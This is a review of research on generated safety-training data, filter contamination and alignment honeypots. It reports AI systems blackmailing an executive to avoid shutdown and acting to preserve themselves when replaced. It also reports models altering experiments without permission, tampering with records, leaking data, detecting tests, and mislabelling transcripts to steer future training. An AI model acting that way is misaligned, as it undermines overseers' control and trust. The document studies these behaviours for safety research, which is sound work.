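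The method depends heavily on the debate. In one comparison, accuracy on human-labelled test cases was 85% with the debate, 58% with no check, and 53% when a single model criticized and revised its own examples. The check may matter less for ordinary generated data than for BARRED, which deliberately asks for borderline cases and sets each label before generating the text.

Mazza and Levi tested filters for four policies, which concern how a chatbot responds to repeated messages, whether it reveals employees' locations, whether a research plan follows its instructions, and whether a text gives health advice. The table shows the filters' accuracy on the human-labelled tests.

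| Task | Test cases | GPT-4.1-nano, untrained (%) | GPT-4.1-nano, trained with BARRED (%) | GPT-5-mini, untrained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated messages | 158 | 52 | 96 | 94 |
| Employees' locations | 112 | 70 | 87 | 87 |
| Research plans | 164 | 52 | 93 | 92 |
| Health advice | 200 | 80 | 89 | 73 |

Generated examples improved the small model on all four tasks. On three of them, it only matched GPT-5-mini, the model that wrote the examples, to within the margin of error. The small filter's advantage on those three tasks is that it is faster and cheaper to run.

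Mazza and Levi assembled much of the test data themselves. Only 34 of the 158 cases on repeated messages and 22 of the 112 on employees' locations came from an existing benchmark. For the planning task, they took 82 existing plans, fixed a fault they all shared, and had a person add an error to a copy of each. Only the health test came entirely from an outside dataset. GPT-4.1-nano gained least on that test, but it also started highest there. An open 14-billion-parameter model rose from 60% to 85% on the same test.

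The researchers also generated a second test set for each task with a similar procedure and had a person verify the labels. The trained GPT-4.1-nano scored 99% on the generated health test, 10 points more than on the human-labelled one. The untrained model had a similar gap of 11 points, so the generated test was easier and the Inflation Score is about −1. On research plans, the open model improved from 40% to 98% on the generated test and from 50% to 92% on the other, an Inflation Score of 16. A developer with only the generated test would have overestimated that improvement.

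### Gains over the same filter without generated data

For *Fence*, Lakara and colleagues generated only the unsafe examples and took the safe ones from real queries. A generator writes unsafe queries, and a second model compares each one with a real query, labels one of the two as artificial, and outputs an explanation. A third model uses those explanations to rewrite the generator's instructions, so that later queries are harder to tell from real ones. Lakara and colleagues trained one filter, for queries outside a chatbot's subject, on 250 generated queries and another, for prompt injection (attempts to override a chatbot's instructions), on 500.

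Every unsafe training example was artificial and every safe one was real, so a filter could do well in training just by learning to recognize generated text. Lakara and colleagues therefore tested only on real queries that people had labelled. A filter that had learned only to recognize generated text would have classified all of these queries as safe.

On this test, the prompt-injection filter had a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for safe and unsafe queries) of 0.92, compared with 0.45 for the same small model without training. Training raised the off-topic filter's macro F1 from 0.44 to 0.66, but its accuracy fell from 77% to 76%. Both untrained scores are what a program would get by answering "safe" every time, so this baseline is equivalent to having no filter. A filter trained on queries from a single pass of the generator is a fairer baseline, and it scored 0.86 on prompt injection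 and 0.45 on off-topic queries.

Apple's 300-million-parameter filter was trained with much more generated data. Ilin and colleagues generated up to a million queries, a fifth of them paraphrases and the rest new, and compared the resulting filter with the same model trained on the original data. The table gives F1 scores on four public benchmarks.

| Training data | OpenAI Moderation | ToxicChat | HarmBench | WildGuard |
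|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| With 100,000 generated queries | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| With 500,000 generated queries | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| With 1 million generated queries | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Original, after removing suspect examples | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.87 |

The gains are modest and uneven. On ToxicChat, the first 100,000 generated queries helped, but adding another 900,000 reversed some of the gain. HarmBench contains no safe prompts, so its scores don't measure false alarms. The result in the last row most weakens the case for generated data. Ilin and colleagues removed original examples that the filter kept getting wrong, which were probably mislabelled, and the F1 scores were at least as good as with a million generated queries.

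They also trained a generator by rewarding it for queries that the filter misclassified. It learned to write unsafe queries when asked for safe ones and safe queries when asked for unsafe ones, so the labels were wrong and the filter's errors were inevitable. After two rounds, F1 on ToxicChat had fallen from 0.69 to 0.47.

The Apple results are also weak evidence of how well the filter handles unfamiliar prompts. The generated queries started from public datasets that included ToxicChat and WildGuard, two of the four benchmarks, so the training data resembled the tests even if no test item was among the seeds. In another experiment, Ilin and colleagues kept only generated queries close in meaning to validation examples from ToxicChat. F1 on ToxicChat rose from 0.55 to 0.77, but they report no score for this version on any other benchmark. Part of this gain may be inflation, because the queries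 were selected for their similarity to ToxicChat.

In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) of Nvidia had a large model explain why the label on each existing prompt was right, then trained a filter to write such an explanation before its verdict. This raised average F1 only from 0.832 to 0.841 on standard benchmarks, but from 0.845 to 0.878 on policies the filter had not trained on. With 500 examples and their explanations, the averages were 0.828 and 0.864 respectively. The main results include no filter trained on 500 examples without explanations, so it's unclear how much the explanations reduce the number of examples needed.

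### Ten filters on public and new prompts

Most of these tests use public benchmarks or data assembled by the filter's developers. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten openly available filters on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 prompts written for the study. The paper gives separate results for nine of the ten. The last column of the table, calculated from the published percentages, corrects for a problem with the comparison.

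| Filter | Accuracy, public prompts (%) | Accuracy, new prompts (%) | Fall (points) | Fall on harmful prompts only (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0 | 33.8 | 57.2 | 53 to 62 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1 | 41.5 | 45.6 | 39 to 48 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8 | 24.1 | 40.6 | 22 to 31 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2 | 27.6 | 38.6 | 18 to 27 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8 | 46.9 | 37.9 | 31 to 40 |
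| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5 | 29.7 | 27.8 | 0 to 9 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1 | 24.8 | 26.2 | −6 to 3 |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9 | 51.0 | 9.9 | 3 to 12 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2 | 49.7 | 6.5 | −4 to 5 |

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate filter on the public prompts, but its accuracy fell the most on the new ones, by 57 points to 33.8%. With only 145 new prompts, that score has a margin of error of nearly 8 points either way, so chance can't explain the fall, though it could explain Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's fall of 6.5 points. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger, because more than half of the new prompts belong to two categories, and a filter that misses one prompt in a category will probably miss others like it.

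The comparison is flawed because the two sets contain different proportions of harmless prompts. According to the paper's totals, about 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A program that allowed every prompt would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one. The 32-point drop would look like worse detection of new attacks, even though the program detected no attacks in either set.

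The last column removes this effect by counting only harmful prompts. The figures are ranges because the paper doesn't report how many of the ten harmless new prompts each filter allowed. LlamaGuard-3-8B's fall of 26 points almost disappears, because the filter caught only about a fifth of the harmful prompts in each set. The falls for Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B remain large.

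Young recommends judging filters mainly by how little their performance drops on new prompts, and suggests that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B and LlamaGuard-3-1B may be better choices where new attacks are likely. But a filter's drop can also be small because it catches few harmful prompts to begin with. Those two filters caught about half of the new harmful prompts, more than most of the others, but failed to give the right verdict on over a third of the harmless prompts in the full test.

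Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's results are particularly hard to interpret. It correctly flagged 49.9% of all harmful prompts and wrongly allowed only 12.5%. For the rest, the study's software presumably couldn't read the filter's answer as a verdict. In 11.1% of cases this filter began to carry out the request instead of classifying it, and Nemotron-Safety-8B did so in 13.6%.

### Why the fall does not establish contamination

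The paper's abstract suggests that public benchmark scores may mislead because the filters trained on the benchmarks. Its limitations section is more careful, and says the gap between scores on public and newly written prompts could also come from differences between the prompts themselves, overfitting to particular styles, or real differences in ability.

Young designed the new prompts to test attacks that seemed likely to succeed, not to match the public prompts, so performance would be expected to fall even for a filter that had never trained on a benchmark. Some labels are also open to dispute. The labellers agreed closely, but at least one of the few prompts printed in the paper would be harmless coming from most people. A filter that allowed it might have been applying its developer's policy correctly.

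Difficulty also varies widely within the public set. The filters' average error rate was between 9% and 28% on the categories of JailbreakBench, a standard benchmark. It was 57% on a collection of jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training) that had circulated in 2022 and 2023. Public prompts can therefore be hard for filters even when developers have had years to train on them.

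Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, however, because all the filters were tested on the same new prompts. Qwen3Guard did better than Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B on the public set but 13 points worse on the new one, a gap slightly larger than the margin of error. The filters themselves must also differ in some way, perhaps because of leaked test prompts, a narrower range of training examples or a different policy.

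Narrow training can produce a fall of this size without any leak. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) found this in *UNIGUARD* with a smaller filter from the Qwen3Guard family. The filter did well on standard prompts and responses but failed when similar dangers appeared in records of an AI agent's actions, or when it had to apply a policy supplied with the case. Its F1 scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, were 10 and 4 on two such benchmarks and 57 on a third.

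Pham and colleagues took 1,000 cases from public safety datasets and used a generator to rewrite them as conversations, records of one agent's actions, and records of several agents working together. After training on these, the filter scored 66, 65 and 75 on the same three benchmarks, an average gain of 45 points. Ordinary fine-tuning on the generated data accounted for 32 of those points. The other 13 came from additional training objectives, one of which teaches the filter to treat versions of the same case alike. Average F1 on eight standard tests hardly changed, so those tests would not have revealed the original weakness or the improvement.

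The new scores are less impressive than the gain. A filter that flagged every case would get an F1 of 67 on a benchmark where half the cases were unsafe. The main results don't include false-alarm rates, so part of the gain on unfamiliar formats may come from the filter flagging many more cases, after flagging almost none before.

### A comparison that would separate the causes

To measure leakage, researchers would need to rebuild the public prompt sets, as Haimes and colleagues did for part of TruthfulQA. The drop in a filter's score from the original prompts to the rebuilt ones would estimate how much exposure to the originals had raised it.

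A filter may do worse on newly written prompts because its training was too narrow or because the prompts are harder. One way to tell is to train a second copy of the filter on generated examples of the new kind of attack, after removing any duplicates of test prompts. If the second copy does better, that would suggest gaps in the original training data. Someone else should write the final test, to check that the filter hadn't just learned one writer's habits. People who haven't seen the labels should also classify the prompts, because a filter can't reliably get a prompt right if informed people disagree about it.

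Suppose a filter scored 91% on the public harmful prompts, 85% on the rebuilt ones and 34% on the new kind, and training on generated examples raised the last score to 70%. Of the 57-point drop between the public prompts and the new kind, about 6 points would come from familiarity with the public prompts, 36 from narrow training, and the remaining 15 from difficulty or disputed labels. With different intermediate scores, the same drop could just as well be 40 points from familiarity, 10 from narrow training and 7 from difficulty or disputed labels. The first split would be a reason to use more varied training data, and the second a reason to build a new benchmark.

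Young's study includes only the first and third of these four scores. Young also withheld the detailed templates for the new prompts to prevent misuse, so other researchers cannot check the labels or build a matched set.

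## Training on imitations of alignment tests: developers' reports

Young tested other companies' filters and had to guess their training data. Anthropic chooses the training data for its Claude models, so it could check directly whether training a model for a safety test improves anything besides the score. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for honeypot evaluations, which tempt a model to do harm.

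### The honeypots and their imitations

In the best-known scenario, a model handles email at an invented company. The emails reveal that an executive plans to shut the model down and is having an affair, and the test records whether the model threatens to expose him. Other scenarios give the model a chance to sabotage a competing AI's research or to frame a user for serious crimes. Anthropic uses the term "agentic misalignment" for harmful actions that a model takes to advance its goals while working as an agent, with tools and little supervision. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same research, reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time.

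Kutasov and colleagues attribute the misbehavior to a gap in Anthropic's safety training for the Claude 4 models, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats without tools. They suggest that in situations this training doesn't cover, a model falls back on what it learned from general text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. This explanation fits the finding that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

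The researchers' first remedy was to train the model on imitations of the test. Claude wrote tens of thousands of scenarios in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. In one, an AI that assesses damage to fishing boats is about to be tested against a competitor, and staff emails suggest sabotaging the competitor's system. The scenarios are benchmark-adjacent data, since they share the test's plot but none of its items. The researchers collected responses, used a language model to discard any in which the assistant chose the unethical option, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of the rest.

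| Data added to Claude Sonnet 4's training | Tokens | Misaligned actions, average of three honeypot evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Imitation honeypots, harmless responses | 30 million | 15% |
| Imitation honeypots, responses that reason about values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Ethical advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

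Training on harmless responses alone made surprisingly little difference. The researchers then generated responses with an added instruction telling the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to oppose deception, and deleted the instruction before training. The assistant turned down the unethical option in both sets of responses, but explained its reasons more often in the second. Some comparisons gave similar results when every dataset had exactly 8,000 transcripts, so the number of examples doesn't explain the improvement.

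### A lower score without a better audit

Kutasov and colleagues also put the trained models through an automated audit, in which one language model invents situations and plays the user, and a model then grades the conversation. Training on the imitation honeypots did not reduce misalignment in this audit. They call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. Most of the fall from 22% to 1% seems not to reflect a real reduction in misalignment, which is similar to the shallow generalization that Spiesberger and colleagues found on reasoning tests.

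The audit is an imperfect control, though. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the developer's report on that model, describes an audit of this type. The overall score is an average over hundreds of scenarios, and it covers helping people with misuse as well as harmful actions the model takes on its own initiative. Training that actually stopped self-interested sabotage might barely change such a score.

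The ethical advice set consists of chats in which the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. In one, a user in charge of a power grid's cybersecurity asks how far automated defences should be allowed to act without human approval. The model declines to name a figure and asks what went wrong in an earlier incident that cut off 47,000 customers. Training on 3 million tokens of such advice lowered the honeypot rate as much as training on 85 million tokens of imitations had, and it gave the best overall result in the audit.

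In the last step of generating the data, Claude rewrites each response to follow the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should think, behave and weigh competing goals. When the researchers left out that step, training on the same subject matter gave a honeypot rate of 19%, hardly better than with no extra training.

The advice differs greatly from the test in form but less in purpose. The researchers began generating it from a summary of the behaviour that worried them, a model's willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests. They also tried many versions of their datasets. If they used the honeypots to choose among those versions, some information about the test influenced the choice, as it does when a developer filters training data with a benchmark. The audit result is therefore better evidence for the advice than the honeypot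 score is.

### Generated documents and stories

Synthetic document fine-tuning starts earlier in training. The researchers train a base model on generated text that resembles ordinary web pages before training it on chats. Claude listed about a hundred document types, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and split them into several thousand subtypes. It then drafted documents for each subtype, and another instance of Claude revised them. The instructions banned overused names, including Chen and Sarah. Some documents discuss the constitution, and others are stories about AIs that behave well, often in ordinary difficult conversations.

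Training on a large collection of documents with an emphasis on stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The 65% baseline is for blackmail alone, apparently in a model with only generic chat training after its base training, whereas the 22% baseline in the table averages three evaluations of the finished Claude Sonnet 4. Because the baselines differ, we can't tell from these results whether documents work better or worse than advice. But the drop is evidence that a model can improve on the test without being trained on anything like it, since the stories were not about blackmail and the constitution doesn't mention the scenarios.

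The models may have learned some of this as facts about a character rather than as a guide to their own conduct. They answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, and Kutasov and colleagues still found this gap in Claude Opus 4.5. The improvement did, however, survive the next stage of training, reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses. When the researchers trained four versions of a smaller model this way, the versions that started out better aligned remained better aligned than the others.

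A much simpler change was to add tool definitions and more varied instructions to ordinary safety chats. This also made performance on the honeypots improve faster, by a small but significant amount, even though none of the chats required the tools.

### What the system cards reported

According to Kutasov and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are the only released models trained on the imitation honeypots. Anthropic ran Sonnet 4.5 on about 52,000 prompts from its agentic misalignment tests and recorded two deceptive actions. The system card does not mention the imitations where it reports this result. Seventeen pages later, in a list of datasets for a study of the model's internals, it describes one set of artificial honeypots as coming "from a distribution very similar to ones we used in training".

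Kutasov and colleagues later wrote that in situations far from its training data, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves much more often than Opus 4.5 or either of the Claude 4.6 models. Nobody could have inferred this difference from the count of two deceptive actions in 52,000.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran something closer to a control benchmark. It tested an early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 in varied artificial scenarios in which the model learns that it will be replaced. The snapshot acted to preserve itself about half as often as Sonnet 4 did, a much smaller improvement than the fall from 22% to two in 52,000. The comparison is rough because the institute's automated judge may have counted milder behaviour. In many of the remaining cases, the model justified its actions by citing security concerns or doubts about whether the replacement was legitimate.

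Sonnet 4.5 also improved on Sonnet 4 by more than 50% in Anthropic's own audit. Anthropic had broadened its safety training in other ways by then, so this gain doesn't show that the imitations helped.

Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* withholds the full results of the agentic misalignment tests. The card says the model often remarked that it was in a test, in all three families of scenario, so Anthropic didn't trust the results to represent its behaviour in a real case. A bad result would still have been alarming, but the card reports almost perfect behaviour, with a handful of bad cases that may have come from the model misunderstanding the scenario.

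Anthropic's shorter account of *Teaching Claude Why* is less cautious. It says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has achieved a perfect score on the test, meaning that it never resorts to blackmail. Both statements can be true, since the bad cases may have involved other scenarios. But the first of these models had trained on imitations of the test, and Anthropic had declined to treat its result as evidence of safety.

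The zeros from Opus 4.5 onwards are better evidence because those models did not train on the imitations, but they may have been exposed to the test in another way. Kutasov and colleagues point out that Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 finished their basic training before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so neither could have learned of it there. They don't say the same of later models, whose training text could include discussions of the scenario. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 claims "little significant contamination or Goodhart's Law risk" in the model's alignment assessment. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes unreliable once people optimize for it.) Outsiders can't check this claim because Anthropic keeps the training data private.

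### Recognizing a test and practising for it

Haiku's remarks point to a second way a low score can mislead. Suppose two models never blackmail anyone in the honeypot. One has practised refusing blackmail in thousands of invented offices. It will probably refuse in a real office too, but it may still falsify a laboratory report, because it never practised refusing to do that. The other refuses only because the emails look staged, and could blackmail somebody as soon as they look real.

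Training on thousands of staged scenes may also teach a model to recognise them. Sonnet 4.5 refused or voiced suspicion that a scene was staged in about 13% of the audit's transcripts. Anthropic suspects this is connected to its expanded safety training, which covered behaviours broadly similar to some of those in the tests. It also compared an early snapshot of the model with the final one. On the artificial honeypots, the internal feature whose activity grew most was one the researchers labelled "fake or suspicious content". They measured it only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks can't have caused the increase.

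The UK institute's results suggest that the training did not make Sonnet 4.5 better at telling tests from real use. The snapshot mentioned being in an evaluation in 16.6% of the institute's scenarios, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Opus 4.1. But when the institute told the models to classify situations as tests or real use, the snapshot did no better than earlier models. The training may have led the snapshot to use an existing ability more often.

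If a model scored well only because it recognised the tests, suppressing that recognition would bring the bad behaviour back. Researchers can try to suppress it by damping the internal activity associated with it. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that this raised Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate from 0% to about 7% on the original scenario. Anthropic's system card reports similar experiments on several tests, in which Sonnet 4.5 usually behaved better than Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1, and no worse even in the worst case.

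Recognition of the test therefore seems to explain some of the low score, but not all of it. Suppressing that recognition can't show whether the rest came from better values or from practice on imitations, because practised behaviour should persist without it. Suppression may also leave some recognition in place.

Counting how often a model remarks that it is being tested is becoming a less useful way to check whether it recognizes tests. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes that model's system card as saying that it can often distinguish evaluations from real use even when it doesn't say so. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi reports that Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 voiced this recognition more than Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview did. A developer who trained a model not to make such remarks could lower the count without changing what the model recognizes.

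### New scenarios in summer 2026

New scenarios expose narrow practice better, for the same reason that Young's newly written prompts exposed weaknesses in safety filters. Lynch and colleagues built four. In the first, a model runs experiments at an AI company and has objected to one that will remove another model's ability to report on itself. In the second, the model is deployed on the laptop of a company founder who is hiding a $35,000 payment to himself from his investors. In the third, the model finds that its employer is about to publish a misleading safety result. The table shows how many of 20 runs per model ended in each kind of misbehaviour.

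| Model | Secretly altered the experiment | Openly altered or blocked it without permission | Tampered with the founder's records | Sent the safety data to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 7 | 13 | 0 |
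| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0 | 3 | 19 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0 | 8 | 20 | 1 |

All the Claude models in the table had perfect scores on the blackmail test, yet each sometimes overrode its instructions or helped to hide evidence. These results show that a perfect score on a few scenarios is weak evidence of how a model will behave in others, even without imitation training. They don't show the effect of that training, because none of these models trained on the imitation honeypots. Openly halting an experiment is also a much milder offence than blackmail.

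Lynch and colleagues warn against using the figures to rank models. They searched for scenarios that would produce failures and refined them against particular models, including Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Another model's low failure rate may only mean that they hadn't found a version of a scenario that would make it fail.

Their fourth scenario is relevant to how developers produce and test safety data. A language model had to label 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused an instruction, for example to help with mass surveillance. The correct label was "non-compliant". When told that transcripts with this label would train future models not to refuse, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time. When the prompt reversed the consequence, it did so 16.7% of the time. With a stricter definition of compliance and the original consequence, it gave the wrong label 6.7%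 of the time, but it mostly failed to give a valid label, usually because it declined to choose.

Kutasov and colleagues used a language model to filter their transcripts, and Anthropic's audits use Claude models as graders. A judge probably has no motive to falsify its labels when it filters for good behaviour, so this result doesn't discredit their data. But developers should check a judge's labels by hand when the judge might object to how people will use them.

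### How much outsiders have checked

Most of the evidence about Claude comes from the company that sells it. The published account includes no outside replication of the central comparison between imitation honeypots and advice, and other researchers can't repeat it on Claude Sonnet 4 without access to the model's weights. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that the methods may work differently with another developer's models and tests.

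Outside testers, including the UK institute and the nonprofit Apollo Research, examined Sonnet 4.5 before its release, on fairly short notice. Apollo found strategic deception in none of its tests, compared with up to 12% for other models. But the snapshot it tested referred unambiguously to being in a test 58% of the time, against 22% for Opus 4.1, and Apollo could not rule out that this partly explained the low rate of deception.

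*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that Anthropic's assessments rely largely on evaluators from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. This resembles the bias that *Preference Leakage* found when one model family acts as both teacher and grader. For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic partly addressed the problem by running a second audit with auditors and graders from three companies. Sonnet 4.5 still came out best, slightly ahead of GPT-5, but this audit had no filter for implausible scenarios.

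### Agent data that worsens safety scores

Generated training data can also make a model less safe, even after filtering removes everything that looks harmful. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, Dixit (2026) tested this on the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about 1,000 records of an agent at work, each a series of commands and results with no written reasoning. In some, the agent did something harmful along the way. For instance, while analysing students' quiz answers, it slowed down an unrelated program by lowering its priority. Gemini then produced a second version of the dataset without any of the harmful steps.

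After training on each dataset, Dixit ran one of the agentic misalignment scenarios 1,000 times and counted how often the model leaked confidential information.

| Training data | Leaking (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 4.6 |
| ToolACE, a public set of tool-use examples | 7.3 |
| Harmless records written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0 |
| Harmless records written by Gemini | 15.5 |
| Records with harmful steps, after filtering | 24.6 |
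| Records with harmful steps, unfiltered | 24.9 |

Filtering made almost no difference. Dixit concludes that the instruction to write harmful behaviour left traces throughout the records, perhaps in the order of commands or choice of tools. This would extend earlier work by Cloud and colleagues, who found that one model can pass a trait to another through unrelated data, such as lists of numbers, as long as both started from the same base model.

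The explanation is plausible but not established. Cutting steps out of a record can leave odd jumps, which might also affect training. Removing an equal number of steps at random from the harmless records would test this. More than half of the rise, about 11 of 20 points, also occurred with records that Gemini wrote as harmless from the start, so harmful intent can't be the main cause. All the figures on leaking come from a single prompt, and the study used one model. Blackmail stayed below 3% whatever the training data, and the model never schemed in a separate set of tests.

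Kutasov and colleagues found a similar effect, but theirs was beneficial. The assistant in their training data refused to misbehave whether or not the generator had received the extra instruction about ethics, but training on responses written under that instruction reduced misaligned actions to 3%, compared with 15% for responses written without it. In both studies, an instruction that never appeared in the training data influenced the model trained on it. Anyone reading Anthropic's transcripts could see the additional reasoning, whereas Dixit found nothing suspicious in the tool names.

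Dixit also ran TruthfulQA and three other standard safety benchmarks, on which the models got worse by broadly similar amounts whichever dataset they had trained on. A developer who relied on those scores would have missed that the filtered records had a higher rate of leaking (24.6%) than the public examples (7.3%).
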